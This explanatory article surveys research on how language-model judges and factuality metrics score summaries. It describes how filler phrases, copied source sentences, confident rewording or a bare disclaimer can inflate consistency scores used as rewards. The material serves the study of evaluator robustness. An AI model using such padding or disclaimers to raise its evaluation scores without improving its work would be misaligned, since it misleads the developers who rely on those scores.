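# How language-model judges of summary factuality respond to manipulated text

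## How a language model scores a summary against its source

Automatic factuality evaluation uses software to estimate whether a summary agrees with its source document. Language models, the programs behind chatbots and most current summarisers, write fluent summaries that sometimes contain details the document lacks or contradicts, and paying people to check thousands of summaries costs too much. Since 2023, many developers have used a second language model, which researchers call a judge, to do the checking. They paste the document and the summary into a prompt, ask how well the two agree, and record the score the judge returns. A prompted judge relies only on written instructions, with no training for the task.

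Developers use the scores to compare summarisers and sometimes as a reward signal when training new ones. A change in wording can then raise a summary's score even if the content is no better, so it is useful to know how the scores respond to padding, hedging, or a small falsehood in an otherwise careful text.

### Consistency and truth

These judges are supposed to measure factual consistency. A summary is consistent when its source supports everything it states, whether or not those statements are true. In *TOFUEVAL*, a benchmark of summaries of interviews and council meetings, Tang, Shalyminov and colleagues (2024) accept a sentence if the document states or implies it, and accept a whole summary only if every sentence passes. They score completeness separately. A single correct sentence about a forty-page report is consistent but nearly useless, so coverage, the share of the source's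 important content that the summary conveys, needs its own score.

An invented news item of four sentences will serve as the source for a running example:

> Dunsley town council met on Tuesday to discuss the old footbridge over the river. An engineer told the meeting that rust had damaged two of the bridge's six supports. The council then voted 7 to 4 to close the bridge from 1 March. The bridge may reopen by autumn if the county agrees to pay half the repair bill.

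And here is a summary of it with one error:

> Dunsley council voted to close the old footbridge after an engineer reported rust damage to four of its six supports. The bridge may reopen by autumn if the county agrees to pay half the repair bill.

The source says two supports and the summary says four. Everything else in the summary has support.

If the summary also mentioned that the bridge opened in 1911, and it really did, the addition would be true but inconsistent, because the source doesn't include the opening date. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, call this a factual hallucination. In a real example from the paper, a summary of a BBC article about a candidate for mayor of London correctly dated the election to 2016, but the year did not appear in the article. They also separate intrinsic hallucinations, which misrepresent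 material from the source (the four supports), from extrinsic ones, which add material the source does not contain (the 1911 opening). A summary can also be consistent but false. If the engineer had miscounted and rust had damaged three supports, a summary that gave the number as two would still be consistent with the source, and correcting it to three would make it inconsistent.

Researchers disagree about whether a summariser should avoid adding true information that is not in the source. Maynez and colleagues argued for tolerating such additions, although more than 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations in their data were wrong. The choice can affect whether human or model summaries score higher. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) checked summaries against outside knowledge with four tools, and human-written summaries scored higher than model-written ones by 0.04 to 0.13 on average. Earlier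 work, which mostly checked against the source alone, had favoured the models. Human writers often add context on purpose, and a source-only check counts that context as an error. The source-only definition is still practical for evaluating the judges, because the source and summary contain everything needed to settle a dispute.

### Inside a direct-assessment call

Direct assessment means asking the judge for one number for one summary, with no second summary to compare it with. A widely used template comes from Wang, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Is ChatGPT a Good NLG Evaluator?*, an early test of OpenAI's ChatGPT as a judge of generated text. A call for consistency goes like this:

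1. The prompt names the task and the criterion, here scoring a news summary for consistency.
2. It sets a scale from 0 to 100 and labels the two ends "inconsistency" and "perfect consistency".
3. It defines the criterion: whether the facts in the summary agree with the facts in the article.
4. The full source follows, and then the summary.
5. The prompt ends with the word "Scores:", and the model continues from there, usually with a number and a few sentences of comment.
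6. A short script picks the number out of the reply.

For the Dunsley summary, the model might return a score of 70 and remark that the number of supports is wrong. The procedure doesn't define what 70 means or how many points to deduct for a wrong figure, so another model given the same prompt could reasonably return 40. The score is informative mainly when compared with other scores from the same model and prompt.

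The definition in step 3 can easily let in criteria other than consistency. In their worked example about the sprinter Usain Bolt, Wang and colleagues ask whether the summary reproduces "all facts accurately" and avoids "untrue information". Read literally, these phrases require the summary to be complete and true, not just consistent with its source. ChatGPT's reply mentioned "minor inaccuracies and omissions", although omissions have no bearing on consistency. Wang and colleagues found that the scores were sensitive to the prompt and advised designing it carefully for each criterion.

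A language model may give a comment with its score. It produces text from left to right, so a comment that comes after the score cannot have influenced it. A model can also reach the correct verdict but explain it incorrectly. In *LLMs as Factual Reasoners*, Laban, Kryściński and colleagues (2023) had an annotator read more than 3,600 explanations from sixteen models, all for summaries with known errors. Only three models explained the error correctly more than half the time.

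### The metrics that judges compete with

Older metrics such as ROUGE count the words that a summary shares with a reference text. The Dunsley error barely changes their scores, since replacing "two" with "four" removes only one matching word. Metrics built for consistency check whether the source supports the summary. *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (Ramprasad and Wallace, 2024) sorts these metrics into prompted judges and three other families. The next section covers its experiments.

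Question-answering metrics such as QuestEval generate questions from the summary (how many supports had rust damage?), answer them from the source, and compare the answers. Entailment metrics use a model that estimates whether one sentence follows from another. In the description that Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust the Judges?*, give of SummaC, a metric of this kind, the software scores every pairing of a source sentence with a summary sentence, keeps the best match for each summary sentence, and averages the results. (A variant replaces the step of keeping the best match with a trained component.)

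Specialised metrics are smaller models trained for this task. AlignScore, UniEval and MiniCheck recur in the literature. They are attractive largely because they are cheap to run. A version of MiniCheck with 770 million parameters, very few by current standards, matched the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4 on a standard benchmark at roughly one four-hundredth of the cost.

### Agreement with human labels

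Researchers usually validate these metrics by having annotators label or rate a collection of summaries, then computing how closely the metric agrees with them. For graded ratings, they often use a rank correlation, which is 1 when the metric and the annotators put the summaries in the same order and 0 when the two orders are unrelated. In 2023, the direct-assessment prompt of Wang and colleagues reached a correlation of 0.43 for consistency on SummEval, a set of news summaries with human ratings. That was slightly above the best earlier metric in the comparison, which reached 0.40, and well above ROUGE's single-word version, which reached 0.16.

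For yes-or-no labels the common measure is balanced accuracy:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{share of consistent texts accepted} + \text{share of inconsistent texts caught})$$

A judge that accepts everything scores 50%, however rare errors are in the data.

Prompted judges have improved a lot on such measures. In 2023, Laban and colleagues built the SummEdits benchmark by verifying a small set of summaries by hand and then producing many edited versions, some with errors. Most language models performed close to chance on it, and GPT-4, the best, scored 8% below estimated human performance. A year later, Tang and colleagues found that specialised metrics still outperformed every prompted judge they tried except GPT-4. Scores stayed lower for a while on harder errors. For *SummExecEdit*, Thorat, Laban and Wu (2024) had models insert a single subtle error by replacing one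 span of text. The best judge, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reached 73.7% accuracy, against 60.0% for MiniCheck and 57.4% for AlignScore.

By 2025, large general models mostly scored higher than small specialised fact-checkers. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) pooled examples from 14 fact-checking benchmarks and scored judges by macro F1, which averages performance over the two labels. With no worked examples in the prompt, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 86.0 and OpenAI's o1 scored 85.4. The 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck, a specialised fact-checker, scored 81.2.

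Results from 2026 are higher again, at least on some tasks. In *DocScope* (2026), a benchmark for understanding long documents, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 each matched human consistency labels about 91% of the time, and the paper calls the task "largely saturated" for frontier judges. Judging summaries of conversations seems less saturated. In *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization* (2026), GPT-4o, previously the best judge for that work, scored 0.774 on checking claims, although the newer DeepSeek-V3.2 aligned strongly with the human labels.

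For several reasons, a judge with 91% agreement may not work well on every summary.

Evaluators with equal scores can behave quite differently. Godbole and Jia (2025), in *Verify with Caution*, compared GPT-4 Turbo with a 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck on a dataset where the two had the same balanced accuracy. GPT-4 Turbo accepted 68% of the supported claims and caught 53% of the unsupported ones, while MiniCheck's figures were nearly the reverse. Across the summarisation data, the five evaluators in the study caught only about half of the unsupported claims that copied most of their wording from the source. They also tended to reject supported claims in fresh wording. The evaluators evidently rely partly on shared wording, which is a decent clue on ordinary summaries, but a writer can copy the source's wording and still get the facts wrong.

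The labels also have problems. Seo and colleagues found that about 16% of their 1,749 items were mislabelled or ambiguous, and when they repaired the set, MiniCheck fell from second place to fifth. A more awkward problem is that people often seem to accept a summary that is mostly right, although by definition one unsupported sentence makes it inconsistent. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) had five language models label summaries sentence by sentence, then combined the labels by taking either the minimum (the strict rule) or the mean. Human labels for whole summaries tracked the mean more closely than the minimum for all five models on two of the four benchmarks, and for three of the five on the other two. A metric can therefore rank first because it averages as people do, even if another metric checks more strictly.

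The Dunsley summary shows why the choice between the minimum and the mean matters for manipulated text. It has two sentences, and the first contains the error, so the sentence labels are 0 and 1. The minimum is 0 and the mean is 0.5. Adding an unobjectionable third sentence, labeled 1, raises the mean to 0.67 but leaves the minimum at 0, so padding can raise a summary's score under an averaging rule even though the error remains.

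The most basic limitation is that the collections contain only ordinary summaries, with or without planted errors. Benchmark builders tend, for sensible reasons, to remove text that makes no checkable claims. Tang and colleagues removed 23 model outputs that their annotators did not regard as summaries, and Seo and colleagues filtered out about 42% of their initial examples because the statements were ambiguous or impossible to verify. High agreement on the remaining examples provides very little evidence about summaries that end in empty reassurance or consist of a disclaimer.

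### Invariance and sensitivity

Two simple experiments can directly test what agreement leaves untested. Each changes a summary in a known way and checks whether the score responds as it should. The first tests invariance, which means that the score stays the same when an edit does not change what is being measured. The second tests sensitivity, which means that the score moves in the right direction when an edit does change it.

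*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) brought this idea from software testing to language models. It tested Google's commercial sentiment analyser, among others, which rates how positive a text is. Swapping one place name for another in an airline tweet should not change the rating, but the analyser failed 20.8% of these tests. Adding a sentence like "You are lame" should never make the rating more positive, but the analyser failed 34.6% of those tests. Neither test needs a human label for the original tweet, because both check only how the rating changes.

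*GO FIGURE* (Gabriel, Celikyilmaz and colleagues, 2020), an early paper on summary metrics, lists five conditions for a factuality metric, including sensitivity to the level of factual error and correlation with human judgement. None requires the score to stay steady under harmless rewording. *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (2025) does require this, and all six metrics it tested changed their scores under such rewording.

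It is easy to make a metric that ignores irrelevant changes, or one that responds to real errors. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a thermometer whose reading never changes, which is perfectly invariant. A metric can also track real errors accurately and still give a higher score when empty text is added, so Gharsallah and colleagues hold that a full account of a metric needs tests of both properties.

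Five variants of the Dunsley summary cover the edits that matter here.

| Variant | Text | What a sound score should do |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected | The flawed summary with "two of its six supports" in place of "four" | Rise, to the top of the scale or close to it |
| Paraphrased | After an engineer reported that rust had damaged four of the six supports, Dunsley council voted to shut the old footbridge. It could reopen by autumn, provided the county agrees to meet half the repair bill. | Stay at the flawed summary's score |
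| Padded with a filler phrase | The flawed summary, followed by "The document discusses these matters." | Stay at the flawed summary's score |
| Replaced by a disclaimer | This summary may contain mistakes, and other readings of the events are possible. | Stay well below the corrected summary's score, or give no score |
| More certain than the source | The corrected summary, ending "The bridge will reopen by autumn." | Fall below the corrected summary's score |

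The paraphrased and padded versions start from the flawed summary because the corrected summary already scores near 100, so an undeserved gain would not show.

The disclaimer row is debatable because the disclaimer states nothing about the council or the bridge, so the source can neither support nor contradict it. Someone applying the definition literally could award full marks because the text contains no unsupported claims. That reading is coherent but useless to anyone who wants a summary. It is better for a judge to decline to score the text or give it a low score. If a developer insists on the literal reading, the consistency score needs to be accompanied by a coverage score, which would be zero for this text.

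The error in the last row is subtler than a wrong number. Every word of "The bridge will reopen by autumn" has some basis in the source, but the summary drops the source's "may" and the condition attached to it. Tang and colleagues classify this type of error as a mismatch of tense or modality. In their example, a court ruling could allow thousands of students to graduate, but the summary reports that a judge has allowed it. How far the score should fall is unsettled, because the 0-to-100 scale doesn't specify how to weigh a missing "may" against a wrong count of supports.

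A test of whether a score stays the same after padding also needs to allow for some variation. *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization* notes that judges' scores vary from run to run even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove randomness. A two-point shift after padding therefore means little until someone has scored the unpadded summary several times.

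## Text added or reworded without changing the facts

Padding or rewording a summary without changing its facts should not change its consistency score. Ramprasad and Wallace tested whether it does in a paper that first appeared in November 2024, with a revised version at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2025.

They compared six metrics: QuestEval, which uses question answering; SummaC-Conv, the version of SummaC with a trained component; the specialised models UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck; and a language-model judge prompted with Wang and colleagues' direct-assessment template. The judge ran on GPT-4 in the first version of the paper and on GPT-4o-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, in the final one.

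### What a real correction is worth

A rise of 0.1 after padding is hard to interpret without knowing how much the same metric changes when a summary really improves. To measure that change, Ramprasad and Wallace used GenAudit, a dataset in which annotators marked summaries as inconsistent and then fixed them with as few changes as possible. They compared the metric's scores for each summary before and after the fix. In the Dunsley summary, the fix would change a single word, putting "two" in place of "four".

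Scores from MiniCheck, AlignScore and the prompted judge rose the most, while those from SummaC-Conv and UniEval rose a little. QuestEval's average score did not change, so it failed the sensitivity test before any padding was added.

Ramprasad and Wallace then had GPT-4 edit the flawed summaries in ways that should not affect their factuality scores. It paraphrased them, simplified their sentences, swapped in synonyms, narrowed the vocabulary and shuffled the sentence order. It also rephrased statements using negation without changing their meaning, and added a sentence from the source that had little to do with the summary.

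Adding a sentence from the source to the summary raised most of the metrics' scores at least as much as correcting the error did. In the Dunsley case, the edit might append "Dunsley town council met on Tuesday to discuss the old footbridge over the river." That sentence is accurate, but the summary still gets the number of damaged supports wrong. The rise was largest for QuestEval and SummaC-Conv, and for AlignScore and UniEval it was about the size of the rise for a correction. Scores from MiniCheck and the prompted judge also rose, but by less than they did when a person fixed the error.

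How serious this is depends on what the score is meant to measure. If it measures the proportion of the summary that the source supports, adding a supported sentence should raise it, as in the averaging example in the previous section. Ramprasad and Wallace take the strict view that the score should not change, because the new sentence corrects no errors. On either view, a summariser can raise its score as much by copying an irrelevant sentence as by fixing a mistake, which is a problem in practice.

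Rewording sentences with negation, by contrast, lowered the average scores from all six metrics, most clearly those from MiniCheck, UniEval and the prompted judge. In one example, the original sentence said that an author mistakenly believed a test fell on a certain day, and the edited version said that the author did not realise the test was not on that day, which means nearly the same thing. The judge's scores were otherwise fairly steady. UniEval and SummaC-Conv responded more to the harmless edits than to the corrections.

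### Filler phrases

Ramprasad and Wallace already had reason to think that surface features were driving some of these scores. They had trained a small neural network only on such features, including shared word pairs, shared names, the proportion of new words, and the length of the summary relative to its source. The network could not check claims, yet it predicted human labels about as well as QuestEval, SummaC-Conv and UniEval on documents, and better than all three on dialogue. It did worse than AlignScore, MiniCheck and the prompted judge. For the final version of the paper, they used a shallow classifier to separate easy examples, where surface features are enough to predict the label, from hard ones. Every metric did substantially worse on the hard examples.

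A correlation with surface features doesn't prove that a metric relies on them, so researchers tried to raise the scores directly. For each metric, they took the top fifth of summaries by score and looked for word pairs that were unusually common there. The pooled list of 100 pairs included "the document" and "document discusses", which suggested the filler fragment "the document discusses". They also wrote a phrase endorsing the summary, varying the wording slightly for each metric. For AlignScore, it was "The summary entails the information the document discusses."

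The researchers submitted each phrase in place of the summary, then at the end of it, and compared both scores with the summary's original score. On their own, the phrases scored more than 0.2 above the real summaries on SummaC-Conv, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck, whose scores run from 0 to 1. Added to the end of a summary, they raised its score by 0.1 to 0.15, about as much as a human correction did.

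The effect can be much larger in individual cases. Adding the phrase after a one-sentence summary about the PlayStation 4's release date raised its AlignScore from 0.33 to 0.76. Ramprasad and Wallace picked their examples by hand, so the sizes of the increases are not typical, but the examples give some idea of how the inflation comes about. The last column below is a simple average, added here for comparison.

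| Metric | Summary alone | Phrase alone | Summary plus phrase | Average of summary alone and phrase alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck | 0.005 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| UniEval | 0.48 | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| AlignScore | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| SummaC-Conv | 0.26 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.63 |

For MiniCheck and UniEval, the padded score exactly equals the average of the sentence scores. Taking the minimum instead would remove the gain in these two cases. For AlignScore and SummaC-Conv, the padded score is well above the average, so something else must also contribute, but four examples are too few to identify it.

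Scoring the phrase "The document discusses" at 0.98 is a separate mistake. The phrase is true of practically any document, so a model trained to check whether a source supports a statement may well score it highly, which would be reasonable but not useful.

Ramprasad and Wallace compared these gains with the gain from using a better summariser. They took 115 pairs of documents and summaries where the summarising model was known, and measured how much higher the metrics scored large models such as GPT-4 and Gemini than small ones such as Llama-7B and BART. The fixed phrases alone raised scores by three to eight times that difference, particularly on SummaC-Conv and the specialised models. As suffixes, they raised scores by about the same amount as the better summariser did. A leaderboard built on one of these metrics could therefore rank a weak model above a strong one if only the weak one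 habitually used such phrases.

A generic filler remark about complex topics needing "a multifaceted approach" reduced the score on every metric. A sentence noting that other interpretations were possible raised MiniCheck and UniEval scores about as much as the phrases from the search did, but lowered SummaC-Conv and AlignScore scores. Length alone can't explain this pattern. The subject of the added sentence matters, and sentences that refer to the document or the summary seem to raise scores most.

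### How the prompted judge responded

In the first version of the paper, Ramprasad and Wallace reported that the prompted judge's scores fell when they added the filler. In the final version, they reported that the filler barely affected the judge, and in the abstract they called it "the most robust and reliable" of the metrics they tested. The switch from GPT-4 to GPT-4o-mini may explain some of the difference. In both versions, the filler inflated the specialised models' scores but not the judge's.

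A drop in score also shows that the judge is not invariant to the added text. However, the phrase for the judge was "The summary is consistent with the information the document discusses", which is false when attached to a summary with an error. A judge that counts it as another unsupported statement is arguably right to lower the score, so the phrase is a poor example of an edit that leaves the facts unchanged. The fragment "The document discusses" avoids this problem because it makes no claim about the summary. Lowering the score for that fragment would penalise the summary's grammar, which has no bearing on consistency.

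The judge's explanations sometimes called the filler misleading. The same judge gave inflated scores when a disclaimer replaced the summary (covered in the next section), and according to the final abstract, it probably relies more on what it learned in training than on the source. It was the most robust only in comparison with five other metrics, whose scores were quite easy to change.

### Are the tests fair?

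A natural objection is that hardly anyone ends a summary with "The document discusses." The specialised models never trained on such text, which researchers call out of distribution, so perhaps they can't be expected to score it sensibly.

Ramprasad and Wallace reply that people use these metrics to score arbitrary summaries against arbitrary documents, which makes it unclear what "in distribution" would mean. Their case is helped by the fact that the word pairs came from actual summaries that the metrics had scored highly, so the words are ordinary even if the fragment is odd. The objection is stronger when applied to the size of the effect. A developer who only scores normal output from a few decent summarisers will rarely encounter a bare fragment, and the average distortion in those scores could be much smaller than 0.1.

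GPT-4 produced the rewrites and may have changed a fact while paraphrasing, in which case a change in score could be correct. Ramprasad and Wallace acknowledge this risk but believe such errors were rare. The risk matters a good deal for the rewrites, most of all for negation, but it doesn't affect the filler results, since adding a fixed suffix leaves every word of the original summary in place.

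### The same edits on long documents

Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein repeated the rewriting experiment on long sources in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*. They used human-written summaries from three datasets: 260 of science fiction stories, 351 of judgments from the European Court of Human Rights, and 100 answers that each drew on several computer science papers. The average source length ranged from about 6,000 to 15,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process, depending on the dataset.

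GPT-4o made seven edits to each summary. Six were close to those in the earlier study, and the seventh made the summary more concise. The six metrics were the 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck, UniEval, AlignScore, two versions of SummaC, and BARTScore, which estimates how probable the summary's wording is given the source. None of these metrics is a general model prompted to give a score, so the study provides no direct evidence about prompted judges.

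Most of these metrics can't take in a whole court judgment. For each summary sentence, the software therefore finds the most similar sentences in the source, includes their neighbours, scores the summary sentence against each of these passages, and keeps the best result. The summary's score is the average over its sentences. These are the average scores for the court judgments:

| Metric | Original | Paraphrased | More concise | Source sentence added | Negated |
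|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.40 |
| UniEval | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.39 |
| AlignScore | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.38 |
| SummaC-ZS | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| SummaC-Conv | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| BARTScore | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.07 |

MiniCheck and UniEval hardly responded to paraphrasing or compression. AlignScore lost 0.14 when GPT-4o paraphrased the summaries, about as much as a filler suffix added in the earlier study. Adding an irrelevant sentence from the source again raised most scores, as one would expect from an average. MiniCheck was an odd exception, because its score fell by 0.06 even though a sentence taken from the source should be the easiest kind to support.

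Averages like these can hide instability. If a paraphrase raises half the scores by 0.2 and lowers the other half by 0.2, the average change is zero, but every summary has moved. Mujahid and colleagues therefore also computed the mean absolute change, which ignores direction:

$$\Delta_{\text{abs}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left|M^{(i)}_{\text{edited}} - M^{(i)}_{\text{original}}\right|$$

Here $M^{(i)}$ is the metric's score for summary $i$, and $N$ is the number of summaries. By this measure, the scores were least stable on the court judgments, where AlignScore did worst, and most stable on the computer science papers. Mujahid and colleagues suggest that the same evidence often appears in several papers, so a reworded claim still matches some passage.

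The amount of surrounding source text also made a large difference. AlignScore's average for the unedited court summaries was 0.36 when it compared each summary sentence with single source sentences, and 0.64 when it also included the two source sentences before and after each one. That difference is twice the effect of paraphrasing.

### When a harmless edit isn't harmless

Negation caused by far the largest changes in the long-document study, but this result also deserves the least confidence. Mujahid and colleagues used an entailment model to find sentences in the edited summaries that contradicted the original. The model flagged about 5% of sentences or fewer for six of the edits, but between 54% and 68% for negation, depending on the dataset.

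They regard the high rate as expected because the edit inserts negations on purpose, and a sentence can look contradictory by itself while the summary as a whole keeps its meaning. That is possible, but anyone who read only the edited summary in their printed example would come away with several false beliefs. In a sentence about certain neural networks and fluids, the edit changes "learn from observations" to "do not learn from observations", and it also turns an unsolved problem into a solved one.

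If many of the negated summaries became false, as this one did, then lower scores are the correct response rather than a bad failure on a harmless edit. On the computer science papers, where the example comes from, UniEval's average fell from 0.73 to 0.32 and MiniCheck's from 0.32 to 0.19. AlignScore's barely moved, from 0.21 to 0.20, which would then be a missed error rather than a sign of stability. Mujahid and colleagues note that settling this would require detailed human checking against the sources, which they did not do. The same doubt applies to the negation result in Ramprasad and Wallace, including the drop for the prompted judge, although the example they give does keep its meaning.

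People can check edited text on a useful scale. For *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026), a study of bias in model judges, six graduate students compared 500 model-edited answers with the originals. Half of the edits changed the answer's length and half changed its emotional tone. Three students rated each pair, and one of the questions was whether the edit had preserved every factual claim without distortion. Neither of the summary studies included such a check.

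Ludwick and Hsiao (2026), in *SANE*, automated the checking instead. Their software designs tests for a given judge, and a panel of language models then checks whether the planned edit suits what the judge is supposed to measure, whether the edited text carries out the plan, and whether the expected effect on the score holds for that particular text. A test case counts only if it passes all three checks, so if 90% of the remaining cases passed each one, only about 73% would be usable. The negated summaries could fail the last check, because the score should stay the same only if the facts did. However, a panel of models can make the same mistakes as the model that wrote the edit, so this is a weaker safeguard than human readers.

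### A prompted evaluator whose scores rose

Not every prompted evaluator is as steady as Ramprasad and Wallace's judge. In *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard*, Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4o to score the quality of peer reviews of machine learning papers from 0 to 10, giving it both the review and the full paper. They altered human reviews of 300 papers in ways meant to add no substance, then had GPT-4o score them again.

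They report each change as a standardised mean difference:

$$d = \frac{\mu' - \mu}{\sigma_{\text{pooled}}}$$

The measure is the average score after the edit minus the average before it, divided by the typical spread of the scores. A value of 0.1 means that the average rose by a tenth of that spread.

Rephrasing the reviews with GPT-4o raised the scores by 0.187, and rephrasing them with Llama 3.1, a model from Meta, raised the scores by 0.104. Adding fixed opening sentences that Xu and colleagues call meaningless raised the scores by 0.105. All three increases were statistically significant. On restaurant reviews from Yelp, the two rephrasings had larger effects, 0.300 and 0.453.

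The same evaluator's scores moved much more when the content changed. Deleting every other sentence of a review lowered the score by 1.29, while replacing the human review with one that Claude 3 Sonnet wrote from the paper's abstract alone raised it by 0.715. Claude had not seen the rest of the paper, so a good deal of the score must come from how a review looks.

These scores rose, whereas filler did not raise scores from the judge of summaries. The most obvious difference is what the evaluators were measuring. The peer-review evaluator was prompted to assess understanding, coverage, substantiation and constructiveness, and then overall quality. Ludwick and Hsiao note that the same edit can call for different responses from different scorers. For example, adding relevant detail should lower a score for concision but raise one for coverage if the detail was missing before. Better prose does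 not affect whether a source supports a summary, but it could reasonably affect the overall quality of a review.

The edits were also more substantial than their names suggest. The rephrasing prompt included instructions to improve the writing and correct the grammar, so the result was probably a better-written review. The "meaningless" openings included a line, generated by GPT-4o, that named two strengths and two weaknesses from the review. Although this line repeated what the review already contained, it put the main points up front, where a reader looking for coverage would find them easily, which Ramprasad and Wallace's fragment did not do.

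The two results are compatible. Style probably affects a judge's scores less when the prompt asks narrowly whether the source supports the summary than when it asks broadly about quality. That explanation is plausible but untested, because the studies also differ in their texts, prompts and edits. A cleaner experiment would give one model the same padded summaries under both prompts. People can be swayed by padding too. Xu and colleagues based their openings on a 2023 experiment by Goldberg and colleagues, in which meaningless text raised the scores that people gave to reviews.

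### Single scores and pairwise comparison

A judge can score one text at a time or compare two and pick the better one. Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024), in *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?*, tested summaries and other texts with added phrases optimised to raise a judge's scores. They found that scoring single texts was more vulnerable to these phrases than comparing pairs.

*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) tested how changes of style affect Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5 as judges of chatbot answers. Making the answers of low-ranked models sound more assertive moved those models sharply up the rankings when the judges compared answers in pairs. The rankings changed less when the judges scored each answer separately.

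Both findings could easily be true. When two answers are nearly equal in quality, a pairwise judge still has to choose one, and a confident tone may be enough to decide which. A judge that scores each answer separately can give both the same score. An optimised phrase has a much stronger effect, and a judge that scores answers separately has no unaltered text to compare it with. Switching to pairwise comparison therefore protects against optimised phrases but may make the judge more susceptible to a confident tone.

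### Results from 2026

Most of the evidence so far comes from models that developers have since replaced. General tools for testing newer judges now routinely include rewording. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) checks whether a judge's score stays the same when software paraphrases a response, changes its formatting, or makes it longer or shorter without changing its content. It also includes rewrites that should change the verdict. It uses the same fixed list of tests whatever the judge is supposed to measure.

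Ludwick and Hsiao compared that fixed list with their tailored tests on judges of faithfulness, their term for consistency with a source. They built both sets from 1,200 news and dialogue summaries, ran them on 11 judge models, and compared the resulting rankings with the models' performance on FaithBench, a human-labeled benchmark. The rank correlation was 0.852 for the tailored tests and 0.100 for the fixed list. Eleven models is a small sample, but the gap is wide. At least in this comparison, performance on general-purpose reliability tests barely predicted which judges were good at spotting unsupported claims.

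Neither study isolates filler phrases. No one seems to have repeated Ramprasad and Wallace's experiment with the same suffixes and a 2026 model as the judge. Newer judges may well ignore "The document discusses", since it affected GPT-4o-mini so little, but that is a guess based on an older and smaller model.

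## Disclaimers and hedges in place of content

Filler did not raise the prompted judge's scores, but replacing the whole summary with a hedge did. In the first version of their paper, Ramprasad and Wallace replaced summaries with one sentence: "This summary reflects one possible understanding, though interpretations may differ." The sentence contains nothing from the source and could apply to any document. The judge, which ran on GPT-4 in that version, scored it higher on average than the summaries it replaced.

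### Two neutral sentences

Ramprasad and Wallace called that sentence the qualifier. They compared it with the baseline, the previous section's generic remark about complex topics, which mentions neither the summary nor the document. Some specialised models had already given higher scores when the qualifier followed a real summary, but the judge's scores rose only when the qualifier replaced the summary.

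This makes some sense, because adding a sentence to the flawed Dunsley summary leaves the wrong number of supports in the text, and the judge can still mark the summary down for it. Replacing the summary removes the wrong number along with everything else.

The evidence is thin, though. The paper's text gives no figure for the size of the rise. It describes the replacement as a disclaimer acknowledging possible errors, but the sentence mentions only differing interpretations. The result is also an average over a particular set of summaries. Suppose the judge gave flawed summaries 55, the disclaimer 70 and a correct summary 95 (invented figures). A summariser could then gain by substituting the disclaimer only where its own summary was likely to score badly.

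The final version keeps both sentences and a chart of their effects in an appendix, but its text no longer mentions how the judge responded to the disclaimer. This may be because space was short or because the new judge, GPT-4o-mini, behaved differently. The result is best treated as a plausible finding about one older judge, and it may not hold for the models that developers use in late 2026.

It is also unclear whether the judge detected that the summary was missing. Its explanations had sometimes flagged the filler phrases, but Ramprasad and Wallace did not report how often they flagged disclaimers. Ramprasad and Wallace also thought that people might accept a disclaimer as consistent if asked only about consistency.

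### Nothing to deduct

A disclaimer contains no claims that could contradict the source. The direct-assessment prompt gives the judge no way to reply that there is no summary to score, so the judge has to score the disclaimer. If it scores by deducting points for errors, it will find nothing to deduct.

The problem is easier to see in a metric that counts. Suppose that software splits a summary into separate claims and checks each against the source:

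$$\text{support} = \frac{\text{claims that the source supports}}{\text{all claims in the summary}}$$

A summary with ten claims, eight of them supported, scores 8/10, or 0.80. Adding ten trivial claims that the source also supports, such as that the council held a meeting and that the town has a river, raises the score to 18/20, or 0.90, without fixing either error. A disclaimer contains no claims, so its score is 0/0, which is undefined.

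When a summary makes no claims, the fraction of supported claims is 0/0, and whoever writes the software has to decide how to score it. Scoring it as 1 follows the literal definition of consistency but gives a disclaimer full marks. Scoring it as 0 penalises a summariser for correctly declining to summarise an unreadable document. Leaving the text out of the average can hide a summariser's worst cases. With a prompted judge, nobody makes this decision explicitly, and the score depends on how the model interprets the instructions.

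Coverage deals with the disclaimer. Suppose the source has twelve key facts and the original summary conveys eight of them, for a coverage of 0.67. A common way to combine two such scores is the harmonic mean, which stays low if either score is low:

$$F = \frac{2 \times \text{support} \times \text{coverage}}{\text{support} + \text{coverage}}$$

| Text | Support | Coverage | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
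| Original summary | 8/10 = 0.80 | 8/12 = 0.67 | 0.73 |
| With ten trivial claims added | 18/20 = 0.90 | 8/12 = 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Disclaimer only | 0/0 | 0/12 = 0 | 0 |

The disclaimer now gets zero even if the software scores its support as 1. (If the software scores its support as 0, the formula gives 0/0 again, and the usual convention is to call that zero.)

Padding still raises the combined score, because the trivial claims raise support without lowering coverage. As padding increases, support approaches 1 and the combined score approaches a limit of 0.80. Correcting the two errors raises the score more. Support rises to 1 and, if both errors concern key facts that the summary had missed, coverage rises to 10/12, for a combined score of 0.91. Unlike padding, however, correction requires knowing which claims are wrong.

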